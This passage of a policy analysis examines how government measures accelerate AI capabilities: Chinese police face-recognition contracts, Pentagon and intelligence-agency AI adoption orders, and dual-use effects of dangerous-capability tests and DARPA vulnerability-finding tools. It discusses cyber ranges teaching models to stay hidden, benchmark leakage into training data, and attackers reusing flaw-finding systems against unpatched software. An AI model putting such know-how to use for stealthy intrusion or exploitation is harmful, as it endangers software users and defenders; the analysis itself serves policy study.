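Companies with data-poor contracts took three years to gain an estimated 5.8 commercial products. Companies with data-rich contracts reached the same number about seven months sooner.

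Richer contracts went to older and better-funded companies, which might have grown faster anyway. But the two groups were on similar paths before their contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for company size, contract value and local wealth, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. One weakness is that the study's method of sorting software by customer was right only 72% of the time in checks. The study also counts products, and more products may not mean more accurate ones, although the effect appeared even in video recognition, the most demanding kind.

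Face recognition is a favourable case for this kind of measure because the police already had the pictures and people could label them.

### Orders to adopt AI

An adoption order supplies customers and permission. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy from the Department of War (2026) starts seven projects, including AI agents for planning battles and a scheme to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". It also changes the rules for everyone else:

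- Troops and staff should get the newest models within 30 days of public release.
- An office that refuses a request for data from the department's AI chief must justify itself within seven days.
- A monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

The 30-day rule could matter a great deal for deployment, though it does not make new models arrive sooner. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can, while a month-old model can handle tasks about 17% shorter. An organisation that used to take a year to approve software would gain more from this rule than from most research programmes.

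Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* contrasts the 30-day rule with binding requirements in the defence act for 2026, which the board can't waive. The strategy also requires every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", the term at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. This requirement contributed to the department losing one of the leading suppliers, although the strategy was meant to get the best models to soldiers quickly.

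In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. It gave them 120 days to speed up the purchase of advanced models from several companies and to begin sharing data and models with one another. It also called for a plan, within 90 days, for secure computing centres and a range for testing AI in national security work. For capabilities that depend on special inputs, data sharing is probably the most valuable of these measures, because one agency may hold pictures or recordings that another lacks. But the memorandum depends on Congress for funding, and its deadlines do not show that the work was done on time.

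Critics object that such orders remove safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Another objection concerns testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth including obstacles in "test and evaluation" among the barriers he wants removed. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, co-written by retired general Jack Shanahan, says that the government lacks independent testing capacity, a gap the Pentagon spent years trying to close. It also warns that military algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest and the testing falls short. If testing capacity is scarce, an order that treats testing as an obstacle will speed up delivery of systems that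 commanders have little reason to trust.

### Acceleration that nobody intended

A measure aimed at one use of a technology can speed up another that relies on the same data. When Chinese police forces bought software to monitor streets, shops got better face recognition as a result, whether or not officials intended this.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also help developers build those abilities. A good hacking test sets a clear task and checks the result automatically, which is also what a developer needs to train a model. According to Woeste, one finalist in DARPA's contest is now building a platform to both train and evaluate models and agents. Published answers can also end up in training data by accident, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a set of known flaws.

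Testers can reply that developers already have millions of programming problems with automatic checks, so one more set adds little. This argument is convincing for ordinary coding but less so for rare skills. For example, a realistic cyber range with active defenders would give models practice at staying hidden. Models are still bad at this, and ordinary code can't teach it. Testers could keep such a range on their own computers and publish only the scores, so developers would learn how well a model did without being able to train it on the range. Without the test, governments would learn about the ability from an attack.

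Research meant to protect software can help attackers more directly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the contest systems to build exploits, or could use the real flaws the systems found against users who have not yet installed the patches. Their main reply is that the systems also repair flaws. The organisers also reported the flaws to maintainers privately and withheld details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

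These are good precautions for the flaws that the organisers know about, but they don't cover flaws that other people find with the same tools. When Woeste wrote, 26 of the 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain had found were still unpatched, and anyone can download the system and search the same programs. Criminals already repurpose security professionals' tools in this way, as in the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026.

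The sponsor therefore has to estimate how much sooner a tool would bring both repairs and attacks. If releasing it brings repairs forward by eight months and attacks by five, defenders gain three months. If the tool mostly finds flaws and the repairs have to wait for overwhelmed volunteers, the release may favour attackers. One way to help defenders is to reward repairs more, as DARPA did when it scored a repair three times as high as proof of a flaw. Paying maintainers to check and install the repairs would help defenders further without giving attackers anything they could use.
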